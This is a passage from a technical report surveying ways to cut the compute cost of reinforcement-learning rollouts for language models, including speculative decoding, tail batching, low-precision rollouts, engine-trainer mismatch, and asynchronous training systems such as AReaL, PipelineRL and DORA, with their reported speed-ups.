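OpenAI could test this by training base models from before and after February 2026 with the same reinforcement learning recipe, tasks, grader, group size, length limit, inference engine and chips. Each policy would train until it reached a fixed score on separate test tasks, and the researchers would record the number of rollouts, the average tokens per rollout and the accelerator-hours per token. They would need several random seeds, because some early checkpoints in Bansal and colleagues' study varied so much. The target score would also have to be one that the older model could reach.

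The comparison should include both the models OpenAI released and a pair of models that use the same number of parameters per token. If the newer model in the matched pair needs fewer accelerator-hours, better pretraining has reduced the compute needed for rollouts. If the newer released model still needs more accelerator-hours than the older one, OpenAI has used that gain to make its models larger.

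OpenAI could run a cheaper test, without any training, by generating eight rollouts per task with each of its 13 base models and counting the mixed groups. This wouldn't measure the full cost of learning a skill, but it would show whether the share of these useful groups rose faster after February 2026, as it should if the drop in loss is reducing waste.

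## How far faster inference engines cut rollout cost

In published tests, faster inference engines and better scheduling have usually cut the time for a training step by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. The largest speedups were measured against simple systems, and well-tuned systems gain much less. Some techniques produce exactly the rollouts that the policy would have generated without them. Others save more memory or time by generating rollouts with an approximate copy of the policy, which can destabilize learning unless the trainer corrects for the difference.

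### How training rollouts differ from customer service

Training systems often use the same inference engines as chatbots, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that the two uses have different requirements. A chatbot company can't choose when requests arrive and has to answer each one promptly. A training system has a whole batch of tasks at the start of a step and can run them in any order. In synchronous training, only the time until the last rollout finishes matters, so delaying a short rollout by a minute doesn't lengthen the step if a longer one still finishes after it.

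Training rollouts are also more predictable. The engine generates several rollouts for each prompt and often processes the same prompt again later in training, so earlier rollouts can help predict how long later ones will be and even which words they will contain.

However, after every weight update, the engine has to load the new weights and discard any KV cache it computed with the old ones. AReaL-DTE, one of the systems in the survey, sends the engine only the weights that changed, which are fewer than 2% at each step. This makes copying weights about seven times faster.

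The trainer also needs accurate token probabilities. GRPO compares them before and after an update, so an error too small for a chatbot user to notice, such as 0.31 instead of 0.30, can change what the policy learns.

### Batching, memory and shared prompts

The simplest way to batch rollouts is to start a fixed group and wait for all of them to finish. With continuous batching, the engine instead adds a new rollout as soon as one finishes. This keeps the batch full until no tasks are left to start, and then the batch shrinks as the remaining rollouts finish.

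A paged KV cache lets more rollouts fit in memory. Without paging, an engine may reserve enough memory for every rollout to reach the maximum length. For Llama-3-70B with a limit of 16,384 tokens, that takes 5.4 GB per rollout, so the 500 GB left on eight H100s after loading the weights holds 93 rollouts. With paging, the engine assigns memory in small blocks as each rollout grows. A 1,000-token rollout then needs about 0.33 GB, so the same memory could hold about 1,500 of them.

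Prefix reuse avoids repeating prefill when several requests begin with the same text. If 16 rollouts share a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the engine processes 2,000 prompt tokens instead of 32,000. The saving is small in mathematics, where prompts are short and answers are long, but it can be very large for agents. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context. Reuse reduces the number of tokens the engine processes from 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 to 40,000.

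vLLM and SGLang already include all three techniques, so most training systems benefit from them before researchers add anything new. They also leave some problems unsolved. In the tests of PEARL, Zhu and colleagues used prefix reuse and split long prefills into smaller chunks, but each new tool result still interrupted decoding. Decoding ran at about 400 tokens per second on each GPU between these interruptions and slowed whenever a new prefill arrived.

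### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes the next k tokens one at a time. The policy then checks them all in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position. Decoding is usually limited by the time needed to read the weights, so checking several tokens can take little longer than generating one. Speculative decoding works best with small batches, because large ones already keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

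The engine goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the token's probability under the policy and q(x) is its probability under the draft model. If the engine rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts the whole draft, the same forward pass provides one more token, so a draft of three can produce four tokens.

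This procedure gives every token the same probability as ordinary decoding. The engine can output x by accepting it or by choosing it as a replacement:

P(x) = q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) + P(reject) × max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p − q)

The first term equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q), so it cancels the denominator. This leaves

P(x) = min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

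For example, suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The engine accepts three-quarters of the draft model's A's, so A appears in 60% of cases. It accepts every B, which gives 20%, and replaces every rejected A with B, which adds another 20%, so B appears in 40% of cases. A poor draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't change the distribution of rollouts.

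### NVIDIA's speculative decoding study

Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested speculative decoding on mathematics problems with two 8-billion-parameter models, a Qwen3 base model and the finished Qwen3 reasoning model. The draft model came from a method called EAGLE-3, and training ran on 32 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs.

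With drafts of three tokens, generation became 1.8 times faster for the base model and 1.5 times faster for the reasoning model, and whole steps became 1.41 and 1.35 times faster. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 3% to 33% for the base model and from 60% to 70% for the reasoning model. The accuracy curves were nearly identical with and without speculation.

If s is generation's share of the step and α is the average number of tokens produced per check, the greatest possible speed-up for the step is

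1 / (s/α + 1 − s)

For the base model, s was 66% and α was 3.32, which gives a limit of 1.86. The measured gain was smaller because prefill and running the draft model take time, and checking several tokens takes longer than generating one.

Longer drafts produced more tokens per check but made generation slower:

| Draft length | Generation speed-up, base model | Generation speed-up, reasoning model | Tokens per check, base model | Tokens per check, reasoning model |
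|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.77 times | 1.53 times | 3.32 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1.44 times | 0.84 times | 4.35 | 3.23 |
| 7 | 1.21 times | 0.71 times | 5.06 | 3.48 |

A speed-up below 1 means that speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. N-gram drafting, which needs no draft model, was also slower. For the reasoning model, it produced 2.05 tokens per check but took almost twice as long as ordinary decoding.

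The speedup also depended on the draft model's training data. A draft model trained on general conversations made the reasoning model's generation 1.19 times as fast, compared with 1.53 times for one trained on the mathematics data. Continuing to train the draft model alongside the policy helped the conversation-trained one a little and made almost no difference to the other.

Speculative decoding saves less time when generation and training already overlap. In a test that ran the two on separate GPUs, it shortened the training step from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.24 times. That estimate is uncertain because the time spent waiting for rollouts fell by only 9.8 seconds, and Iso and colleagues put the gain at about 10% in their online summary.

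The study's best-known figure, a 2.5-fold speed-up for a model with 235 billion parameters, is a projection from NVIDIA's own GPU simulator. Nobody trained the model this way. The researchers assumed 2,048 GPUs, 8-bit precision, batches of 4,096 rollouts, and rollouts up to two updates old. They also assumed that each check of a five-token draft would yield four tokens. Under these conditions, simulated generation was about 3.5 times faster.

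Making generation 3.5 times faster makes a whole step 2.5 times faster only if generation takes about 84% of the step's time. The researchers' simulations of synchronous training on 512 GPUs imply a share of about 65%, which would make the whole step about 1.9 times faster. The simulator also seems optimistic. It projected that generation with the 8-billion-parameter model would be 2.8 to 3.2 times faster, but in the experiments it was 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. The settings were different, but some of the gap probably comes from software overhead that the simulator leaves out. Iso and colleagues describe the projections as "opportunity envelopes" and advise readers to focus on the trends.

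The trend toward larger gains in larger deployments is plausible. If the batch size stays fixed, adding GPUs gives each copy of the model fewer rollouts, which leaves it more spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

Other systems use features of training to reduce the overhead of drafting. SPEC-RL reuses the previous rollout for the same prompt and regenerates only the part that the new policy would change. BubbleSpec writes drafts on GPUs that are idle while waiting for stragglers, and Gholipour and colleagues report that it raised throughput by 1.4 to 1.8 times. These methods help less early in training or after large updates, because the policy has changed more and old text is a worse guide to what it will generate.

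### RollPacker and tail batching

Speculative decoding helps a long rollout finish sooner, and scheduling can keep it from delaying the rest of the batch. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues studied batches of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. Three-quarters of the rollouts were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit, so most of the GPUs finished early and then waited for the others.

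RollPacker uses a method called tail batching, which collects the slow prompts and runs them together:

1. In a short round, the system starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more rollouts for each prompt. That makes 160 prompts with 10 rollouts each, or 1,600 rollouts.
2. It keeps the first eight rollouts to finish for each prompt, and ends the round when 128 prompts have eight.
3. It stops the rollouts for the other 32 prompts and puts those prompts in a queue.
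4. After about four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts. The system runs them in a long round, with eight rollouts each and no early stopping.

Four out of five updates avoid the longest rollouts. Training stays synchronous, so every rollout still comes from the current policy. The extra rollouts use more memory but add little time, because decoding is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average duration of the rollout phase fell from 673 to 170 seconds.

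The complete RollPacker system also runs graders during generation, changes how many GPUs share each copy of the model, and starts computing gradients before the last rollouts finish. Gao and colleagues compared it with veRL, a widely used training system, and with another system, RLHFuse, to which they had added some of RollPacker's improvements.

| Model and maximum length | GPUs | Tail batching alone, against veRL | Full system, against veRL | Full system, against improved RLHFuse |
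|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | 16 | 1.30 times | 2.03 times | 1.14 times |
| 14B, 16,000 tokens | 32 | 1.48 times | 2.22 times | 1.68 times |
| 32B, 32,000 tokens | 64 | 2.21 times | 2.56 times | 2.24 times |

Tail batching helped most with the longest rollouts. For the smallest model, more of the gain came from changes to grading. The speed-ups of 2.03 to 2.56 times are for time per step over the first 40 steps. Since both sides of each comparison used the same number of GPUs, GPU-hours per step fell by the same factor.

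Tail batching's short rounds discard the two slowest rollouts for each prompt they keep. This biases the sample if the policy's longer attempts at a problem are correct more or less often than its shorter ones. Gao and colleagues argue that tail batching changes only the order of training because every prompt is eventually used, but that does not account for the discarded rollouts. Any bias did no visible harm in the tests, where validation scores were close to veRL's for about 80 steps, but much longer runs would be a stronger test.

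### Low-precision rollouts and sparse attention

Engines can also generate each token faster by storing the model's weights in fewer bits. Models usually store each weight in two bytes, but 8-bit numbers (FP8) take only one, so the engine has half as much to read. For Llama-3-70B on two H100s, this cuts the minimum time to read the weights once from about 21 to 10.5 milliseconds. With 4-bit weights, which *QaRL* (2026) uses for rollouts, the minimum falls to about 5 milliseconds.

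These are upper limits on the gain. Lower-precision weights don't shrink the KV cache or reduce the time spent waiting for tools. With large batches, arithmetic may also limit speed more than memory does.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the engine reads by letting each new token use only some of the earlier ones. When Llama-3-70B decodes 11 rollouts of 128,000 tokens each, the engine reads 140 GB of weights and about 462 GB of cache at every step. If it read only a tenth of the cache, the total would fall from 602 to 186 GB, a factor of 3.2. With short rollouts, the weights account for most of the reading, so the saving is much smaller.

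Unlike speculative decoding, both techniques change the token probabilities, so the trainer updates one version of the policy with rollouts from a slightly different one. Sparse attention causes this mismatch when it is added only during rollouts, but not when the model is trained with the same sparse attention that the engine uses.

### The mismatch between engine and trainer

The inference engine and the trainer can produce different results even when they use the same weights at the same precision. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can differ because inference engines and training software use different low-level programs, and it can also change with the batch size.

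Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, measured the difference for each token:

δ = log p_trainer − log p_engine

The average difference in log probability was small, but for a few tokens it was close to 1, meaning one probability was about 2.7 times the other. In one example, a Qwen3 model answering an AIME problem wrote "The problem states that", but the trainer assigned the highest probability after "states" to a colon and a line break.

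To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers built VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with either VeXact or vLLM. They used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch, so that the rollouts would not also be stale.

The vLLM run improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Only the engine differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin training.

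Many GRPO systems have the trainer recompute the probabilities of the engine's tokens, but this didn't solve the problem in a test with a smaller model. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the engine's own probabilities avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93.

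Recomputed probabilities don't describe the policy that generated the rollouts. Using the engine's probabilities fixes this, but the trainer still improves its own version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine's version. Zhong and colleagues found that 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction in the first 10 steps of another test.

One common repair is to weight each token by how likely the trainer's version of the policy was to produce it:

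w = p_trainer / p_engine

If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the trainer gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5 in the update. A few extreme weights could dominate the batch, so developers cap the weights or drop the affected tokens or rollouts. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes these corrections for 8-bit rollouts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they are incomplete because a token's weight doesn't correct for differences in the text before it. Even so, Zhong and colleagues found a combination of existing corrections whose results closely tracked those with VeXact.

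Other repairs make the two sets of probabilities agree more closely:

- Batch-invariant programs always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. They give up some speed to do this.
- *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing BF16, the usual 16-bit format, with FP16. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers but rounds them more finely.
- For mixture-of-experts models, the system can record which experts the engine used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones.
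- *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, and passing the engine's exact tokens to the trainer instead of splitting the text into tokens again.

The FP16 paper argues that changing the number format is better than weighting tokens, because weights can correct the training update but can't make the trained policy perform as well in the inference engine as it does in the trainer. This limitation matters most for low-precision rollouts, where developers accept a larger mismatch in exchange for speed. Speculative decoding doesn't remove the mismatch either, because it reproduces the engine's probabilities exactly, including any differences from the trainer's.

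### Matching chips to prefill and decode

Some of the waste comes from using the wrong chip. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, OSDI 2026) compared two Nvidia chips on agent tasks. The H800 is much faster at arithmetic, while the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth and costs about a third as much.

| | Six H20s | Two H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 888 | 1,979 |
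| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 24 | 6.7 |

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which GPU was faster depended on the task. FrozenLake is a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, so the engine repeatedly has to prefill new observations. H800s finished its rollouts in 53% to 98% of the time H20s took, depending on batch size. GEM-Math has fewer than five turns but much longer reasoning in each, so decoding takes most of the time. H20s finished those rollouts in 49% to 79% of the time H800s took.

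Choosing the right chip for the task can almost halve rollout time at about the same cost. RollArt sends each type of task to the chips that suit it, overlaps generation with training, and moves graders to separate machines. It made steps 2.05 times faster than synchronous training and 1.31 times faster than AReaL, an asynchronous system. Those gains come from the whole design, so they don't show how much matching the chips contributed.

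A system can also split a single rollout, using some GPUs for prefill and others for decode. This stops new tool results from interrupting decoding, but the system has to move the KV cache between GPUs. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with 16 GPUs, the best split was 9.7% faster than running both on the same GPUs at a batch size of 32, but sharing was 6.1% faster at a batch size of 96. The best split also changed with the batch size, so a fixed split can be slower than sharing.

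### Why the speed-ups don't multiply

If generation takes 70% of a synchronous step, doubling its speed makes the step 1.54 times faster. If a second technique doubles generation speed again, the step becomes 2.1 times faster than it was originally, rather than 2.37 times (1.54 × 1.54), because generation takes up a smaller share of the step after the first speed-up. If both techniques remove the same waiting time, the second adds nothing and the gain stays at 1.54 times.

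Such overlap is common. Gholipour and colleagues point out that scheduling, stopping rollouts early and speculative decoding all reduce the time lost to stragglers. Larger batches and speculation also draw on the same spare arithmetic capacity. Some combinations interfere more directly. For example, if low precision makes the policy's probabilities less like the draft model's, the engine will reject more drafts.

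Techniques can still work well together. TailSieve, which moves likely stragglers to separate GPUs, was 1.67 times faster than its baseline, and 2.59 times faster when it also used speculation on those stragglers. But researchers had measured the added gain from combining techniques for only two of the 21 pairs of technique families in the survey.

A faster inference engine speeds up agent rollouts less when tools take much of the time. In RollArt's profile of a software task, generation took 54% of a normal step, so doubling generation speed would make the step 1.37 times as fast.

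### Baselines that make gains look large

A speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the new system. The simplest baselines are synchronous systems that sit idle until the slowest rollouts finish. Several papers also compare against a stronger baseline, and their gains are then much smaller.

| System | Gain over the simpler baseline | Gain over the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RollPacker, 7B model | 2.03 times | 1.14 times |
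| RollArt | 2.05 times | 1.31 times |
| StreamRL | 1.12–2.12 times | 1.06–1.41 times |
| PEARL, 8B model | 2.17–2.37 times | Up to 1.27 times |
| PEARL, 30B model | 2.43–2.79 times | Up to 1.36 times |

The figures for StreamRL, which runs generation and training on separate GPUs, come from the survey. StreamRL's developers built the stronger baseline themselves. PEARL's simpler baseline had 20 GPUs, while PEARL could use up to 32 as spare ones became available. Its stronger baseline could also use the spare GPUs. Part of PEARL's larger gain over the simpler baseline therefore came from extra hardware, so GPU-hours fell by less than the speed-up suggests.

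Papers can also report the speed of generation instead of the whole step, or highlight their best configuration. HybridFlow, the research system behind veRL, was 1.53 to 20.57 times faster than its baselines, depending on the setup, so the highest number greatly overstates the gain in some setups.

Leading developers would probably save less than the simpler comparisons suggest. Iso and colleagues note that reports on frontier models typically describe several of these techniques in use together, so these developers already get many of the savings.

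Faster steps reduce the cost of an experiment only if the policy still learns as much from each step. For 50 of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, researchers reported faster or cheaper execution but did not measure whether the amount of training needed to reach a given score changed. With exact speculative decoding, there is good reason to expect no change. For low-precision rollouts, sparse attention and methods that discard slow rollouts, researchers need to compare the GPU-hours used to reach the same score.

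## Training without waiting for every rollout

Suppose a batch contains eight rollouts, each running on its own machine. Seven take 2 minutes and one takes 10. In synchronous training, the batch occupies all eight machines for 10 minutes, or 80 machine-minutes, but they spend only 7 × 2 + 10 = 24 machine-minutes generating. The other 56, or 70%, are idle. With an inference engine that makes every rollout twice as fast, the machines would still be idle 70% of the time.

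Asynchronous training gives each machine a new rollout as soon as it finishes the last one. With the same mix of tasks, a rollout takes 3 minutes on average, so the eight machines finish a batch's worth every 3 minutes instead of every 10. Now suppose the update takes 4 minutes on separate machines:

- In synchronous training, a step takes 10 + 4 = 14 minutes.
- If the machines generate the next batch during the update, but the trainer still waits for that whole batch, a step takes 10 minutes.
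- If the trainer uses rollouts as they finish, a step takes 4 minutes, because the update is now the slowest part.

Asynchronous training removes idle time, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the policy generates. Each batch in the example still needs 24 machine-minutes of generation. Once the machines are always busy, more asynchrony can't save any more time.

Real batches can be even more uneven. Hu and colleagues estimated the idle share in a synchronous run as

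idle share = (longest rollout − average rollout) / longest rollout

This gives an estimated loss of 70% for the example above. In their run, the estimate rose from about 74% at step 20 to 88.5% at step 100, when the longest rollout had 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536. The actual loss is somewhat smaller because decoding speeds up as the batch empties.

### Staleness and the importance ratio

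In asynchronous training, the policy changes while rollouts are still running. If it updates every 4 minutes, a 10-minute rollout can span three updates, while a 2-minute rollout spans at most one. The longest rollouts are therefore usually the most stale.

Staleness also builds up after a rollout finishes, while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the two sources and proposes rejecting some of the stalest rollouts, based on how many are waiting. In tests on mathematics problems, this gave better validation results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time savings, although generating the rejected rollouts still used compute.

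Stale rollouts are a problem because they show what an older policy would do. Trainers correct for this with the importance ratio, the same kind of weight that they use for numerical mismatch:

ρ = (token's probability under the current policy) / (its probability under the policy that wrote it)

The same idea applies to whole approaches to a problem. Suppose algebra always works and guessing never does. The old policy used algebra half the time and guessed the other half, while the current policy uses algebra 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%. The old rollouts score 0.5 on average, but the current policy would average 0.8. Weighting the algebra rollouts by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the guesses by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 corrects the average: 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8.

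Unequal weights make the data less informative, because the result depends more heavily on some rollouts than others. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measure this loss with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / (N × Σw²)

Here w is each sample's weight and N is the number of samples. ESS is 1 when all the weights are equal. In the algebra example it is about 0.74, so 100 stale rollouts are worth about 74 fresh ones.

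The loss is much greater for long rollouts, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently by about 1%, so that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.01. ESS for rollouts of T tokens is then roughly exp(−0.0001 × T), which is 0.99 for 100 tokens, 0.37 for 10,000 and less than 0.02 for 40,000.

Most of the systems described here avoid this by weighting each token by its own ratio. This is much less noisy but, as with numerical mismatch, doesn't correct for differences in the earlier text. Trainers also cap the ratios, which is called truncation. Piché and colleagues set the cap at 5, so a token with a ratio of 20 gets a weight of 5.

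The clipping in PPO and GRPO leaves some large ratios unlimited. For example, if a token in a bad rollout has a ratio of 20, the update weights it by 20. Some newer methods instead mask, or drop, every token whose ratio is too high or too low. All these limits make training more stable by giving less weight to some of the tokens on which the two policies differ most, so the correction is no longer exact.

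### AReaL and separate objectives

In the worked example, the machines finish a batch of rollouts every 3 minutes, but the trainer needs 4 minutes to use it. Finished rollouts would pile up and become increasingly stale. AReaL (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by limiting how quickly it starts new rollouts. The limit depends on a maximum permitted staleness (*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts the rollouts in progress, recomputes their KV caches with the new weights and continues them, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

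AReaL also changes the training objective. Ordinary PPO measures how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the rollouts, and limits that distance. With stale rollouts, this keeps the policy close to an outdated version of itself. AReaL uses decoupled PPO, which limits the distance from a recent copy instead, called the proximal policy. The objective for each token is

(π_proximal / π_rollout) × min(u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where u = π_current / π_proximal

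Each π is the token's probability under that policy, A is the advantage, and clip keeps u between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in a good rollout had a probability of 0.10 under the policy that generated it, 0.20 under the recent copy and 0.22 under the current policy. Ordinary PPO divides 0.22 by 0.10 and gets 2.2, which is above the limit of 1.2, so the token has no further effect on the policy. Decoupled PPO divides 0.22 by 0.20 and gets 1.1, which is within the limit, so the token can still change the policy, with a weight of 2 to correct for its age.

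Fu and colleagues report that AReaL trains up to 2.57 times faster than the best synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final performance in mathematics and coding. *Relax* (2026) gives AReaL's maximum speed-up as 2.77 times.

Recomputing the caches takes time. The adaptive scheduling system avoids this by letting each generating machine finish its current small batch before loading new weights. Each rollout then comes from a single policy, and because staleness is low, the system can use ordinary GRPO.

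### PipelineRL and updates during generation

PipelineRL sends new weights to the inference engine after every update. The engine pauses briefly to load them, then continues each rollout from where it stopped, keeping the KV cache computed with the old weights. Piché and colleagues tested whether reusing the cache matters by comparing token probabilities from the old cache with those from a recomputed one. The probabilities from the old cache were only slightly further from the current policy's. However, the rollouts in this test had at most 2,048 tokens, so the effect could be larger for long agent rollouts.

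The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems for 1,000 updates, using 48 H100s for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at a time. The conventional system's speed on 128 GPUs was estimated from a smaller setup, so the factor of two is less certain than a direct measurement.

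The conventional system couldn't catch up with PipelineRL by generating even larger batches, because training diverged with 64 updates per batch. With 8 or 16 updates, it learned as much from each rollout as PipelineRL did, but it generated rollouts more slowly.

Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts old, or about 49 updates at 1,024 rollouts each, but its effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training with 8 updates per batch. The start of a long rollout may be very stale, but its latest tokens come from nearly current weights. Maximum staleness is therefore a poor measure of how much the data as a whole differs from what the current policy would generate.

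*INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes using the same technique in a large training run, with rollouts tens of thousands of tokens long. To limit staleness, the system discarded any rollout generated by more than a set number of policies.

### APRIL and resumed rollouts

A system can avoid most of the waiting while still alternating between generation and training. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts eight rollouts for each of 64 prompts, although a batch needs only 32 prompts. Once 256 of the 512 rollouts finish, the system stops the others, saves their text and updates the policy. In the next step, it resumes the unfinished rollouts before starting new ones. RollPacker, by contrast, discards the text of the rollouts it stops.

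On a single machine with eight AMD MI300 GPUs, APRIL increased generation speed by 24–44% with GRPO but only 8–11% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. If generation takes 70% of a step, even a 44% increase in generation speed makes the whole step only 27% faster.

About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from interrupted rollouts, and no rollout spanned more than five policy versions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 with APRIL was usually about the same as with ordinary training and sometimes several points higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that slightly stale data makes training more varied and stable. Some of their ordinary runs failed late in training when rollouts suddenly grew to the maximum length, but no APRIL run failed this way. They would need repeated runs to show that staleness caused the improvement.

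### DORA and several policies at once

DORA finishes each rollout with the policy that started it. Some GPUs keep running old versions while others start new rollouts with the latest one. Because a rollout's weights don't change, its KV cache remains valid, and the system can move the rollout between machines without recomputing the cache. In the main tests, DORA allowed policies to be up to three updates old.

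Old versions of the model gradually run out of rollouts to generate, so DORA keeps moving GPUs to newer ones. When Hu and colleagues turned off this reallocation in a test with a 560-billion-parameter model, generation took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

On 128 H800s, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, but only 1.11 times as many as a version of the same software that stopped and resumed rollouts. Stopping and resuming was therefore about 1.9 times as fast as synchronous training (2.12 / 1.11), so most of the gain came from no longer waiting for the slowest rollouts rather than from the choice between the two designs.

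DORA's average training reward stayed close to that of synchronous training for 100 steps. Late in training, the reward was lower with resumed rollouts and with a design that only generated the next batch during the update. That design allowed just one update of staleness, less than DORA, so staleness alone can't explain the ranking. Chance or other differences between the systems may have contributed.

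Hu and colleagues also argue that staleness barely affects the quality of rollouts. Rollouts one update old had a pass rate of 55.6%, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap almost disappeared when they compared problems of similar difficulty. This is weak evidence because they defined difficulty by pass rate, and two sets of rollouts in the same narrow range of pass rates will have similar pass rates whether staleness matters or not. The comparison also doesn't test how well the current policy learns from old rollouts.

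Their data give a better reason not to discard long rollouts. Problems that the policy solved about half the time gave the strongest training signal, and they had longer rollouts than easy problems. A system that discards unfinished rollouts would lose many of the rollouts from these problems.

### ReFlow and replay

Replay means training on the same rollout more than once. Unlike the designs above, it can reduce the number of tokens the policy has to generate. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, allow up to half of each batch to consist of rollouts that the trainer has already used. They give these half the normal weight, so replayed rollouts account for at most a third of the update:

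(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

ReFlow keeps only rollouts from the latest policy and the one before it. The restrictions matter because simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and lowered the final reward.

In the paper's measurements, asynchrony alone wasn't enough to keep the training GPUs busy. When an existing asynchronous system trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the training GPUs were idle 55.8% of the time because the generating GPUs couldn't supply enough rollouts, even though they were idle only 3.5% of the time. ReFlow cut the training GPUs' idle time to 15.5% by replaying rollouts and by moving GPUs between generation and training, which took less than 10 seconds.

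Tian and colleagues report that ReFlow achieves up to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems on as many as 128 H800 GPUs. They count every token the trainer processes, including replayed ones. If generation is the bottleneck and half of every batch is replayed, this measure doubles without the policy generating any extra tokens. The curves of reward against time are better evidence, and they show ReFlow reaching similar training rewards to the other systems in less time, both in mathematics and in a multi-turn coding task.

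### Learning from single rollouts

GRPO makes waiting worse because it needs complete groups. If 5% of rollouts are stragglers, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). Those groups have to wait, and their finished rollouts become stale.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one rollout per prompt instead of a group. To replace the group average, it brings back the value model, the second model that GRPO removed, and updates it twice for every policy update. The trainer also masks tokens whose importance ratio is out of bounds, which for mathematics meant below 0.7 or above 6.

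In tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 asynchronous steps. GRPO with the new masking rule remained stable, which suggests that masking accounts for much of the improved stability. The single-rollout method scored higher than GRPO with masking, with 97.3% versus 93.5% on AIME 2025 and 29.8% versus 27.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference appeared only after about 400 steps.

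Both methods used 128 rollouts per step, but the single-rollout method covered 128 problems and GRPO covered 16. The greater variety of problems may explain part of the gain. Hou and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, so it isn't clear whether the better scores justify the compute used to train a value model.

### The case for synchronous training

Synchronous training avoids staleness altogether, and *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is also easier to debug and reproduce. The paper warns that short rollouts reach an asynchronous trainer first, so early batches can contain too many of them. In the worked example, seven short rollouts finish 8 minutes before the long one.

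Asynchronous training can make research harder to reproduce. The staleness of the rollouts depends on how quickly the GPUs generate and train, so the same code can produce different training data on different hardware. A researcher comparing two algorithms may not know whether a difference in results came from the algorithms or from how stale the rollouts were.

WAR speeds up synchronous training for software agents by switching methods depending on the workload. When each GPU has few rollouts, it uses a form of speculative decoding that takes its drafts from earlier rollouts, since agents often repeat pieces of code. When GPUs are busy, it sends each rollout to a machine that already holds its KV cache. With the largest batches, WAR could reuse about 50% of the cache, compared with about 10% for an ordinary system.

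On 16 H100s with a 32-billion-parameter model, WAR made generation about 1.4 times faster with small batches and 1.6 times faster with large ones. Xu and colleagues ran only five training steps in each setting, so the experiment does not measure how well the policy learns.

Better scheduling can also recover much of the time that synchronous systems lose waiting for stragglers. RollPacker's gain over veRL for a model of the same size was as large as many of the gains from asynchronous training, although the tests used different tasks and hardware.

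### How the reported results compare

| System | Hardware | Reported speed-up | Quality | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | Same number of GPUs as its baseline | Up to 2.57 times | Equal or better final performance | Adjustable limit |
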